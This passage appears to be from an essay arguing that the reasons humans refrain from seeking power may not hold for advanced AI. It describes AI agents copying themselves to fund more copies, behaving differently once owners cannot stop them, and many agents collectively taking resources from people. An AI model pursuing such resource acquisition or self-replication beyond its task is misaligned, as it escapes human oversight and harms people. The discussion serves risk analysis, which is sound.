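People might hold back from seeking more power because they care about others, because they lack the ability, because others would stop them, or because they have better things to do. All four reasons probably play a part, but they wouldn't apply equally to an AI.

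In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that evolution had to give people social instincts to keep them from being ruthless, and that AI programmers don't yet know how to do the same. These instincts would explain Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank. On Byrnes's view, people's decency is evidence about human brains but only weak evidence about planning in general. Language models could pick up some of this decency by imitating people, but he doesn't expect a superintelligence to keep it.

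In a separate discussion about giving AIs legal rights, two writers disagreed about how much these instincts restrain people. One thought that people rarely look for deceptive plans because they badly want to fit in. The other answered that people avoid such plans mainly because the plans tend to fail, and pointed out that many students began cheating once ChatGPT made it easy. The second writer also argued that property and contracts are products of culture, so AI systems facing similar problems might come to respect them for similar reasons.

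Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment gives the second writer some support. About 47% of players never paid for the choice, although 25 cents would have let them raise the other player's earnings by $4. Kindness toward strangers evidently doesn't explain everything. But declining to help someone is much easier than robbing them, so the result doesn't show that most people would do serious harm if they could get away with it.

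Most people never try to take over a country because they lack the ability, and of the reasons not to try, this one is the least likely to keep applying to AI. Grace doubts that intelligence brings power as easily as people assume, noting that very clever people don't obviously have more successful lives. But the gap in ability between a superintelligent AI and any person would be far larger than the gaps between people.

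As the merchants in Moscow found, resistance and law restrain companies as well as people. They can also restrain an AI, but only while people can detect what it does and are strong enough to respond. Punishment would deter an AI only if it cared about losing its money, its access or its chance to finish the task, since it doesn't fear prison as such.

The last reason is that people have limited time. Working 40 hours a week for 40 years comes to about 80,000 hours, and time spent gaining power can't be spent on whatever the power was for. The surgeon with the garden would lose both her work and her garden if she went into politics. An AI agent could avoid much of this tradeoff by running more copies of itself. If a copy costs $20 a day and earns $25, the shop agent can keep running the shop while its copies earn money for more copies. People can hire employees, but employees have their own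 aims, whereas an exact copy may share the agent's goal.

### When nobody can push back

If resistance holds people back, those who escape it should behave differently, and many have. Dictators have killed rivals and started wars. But people who reach such positions usually wanted power badly already, so we can't infer from their conduct what the average person would do with the same freedom. Some powerful people also give up power, as George Washington did when he resigned command of his army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797.

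Research on more ordinary forms of power is also mixed. According to *Cheating at the Top*, some studies have found powerful people more dishonest, but the link varies with the person and the setting. A dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. This fits the idea that power lets people act on motives they already have. If the same is true of AI, an agent's behavior while its owner can stop it may reveal little about what it would do if its owner couldn't.

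Humanity as a whole has gone much further in acquiring resources and power than most individuals have. Byrnes points out that people built language, science and a $100 trillion economy with the same kind of brain their ancestors had in Pleistocene Africa. Other animals could do little to resist. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the total mass of mammals, while people and their livestock make up the rest.

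Hardly anyone set out to take the planet from other species. Farmers wanted fields, builders wanted timber, and most of them were no more power-hungry than the surgeon. The restraint people showed one another did little to protect animals, which couldn't vote, sue or fight back, and people often didn't care enough about animals to leave room for them.

Some competent people are content with what they have, so skill at long tasks is therefore not enough to make an agent seek unlimited power. But these people don't show us what agents would do if they lacked human social motives and nobody was strong enough to stop them. The history of other species also suggests that a group of agents can take control without any of them seeking it. If a million shop agents each wanted a little more warehouse space and electricity, they might leave people with too little of either.
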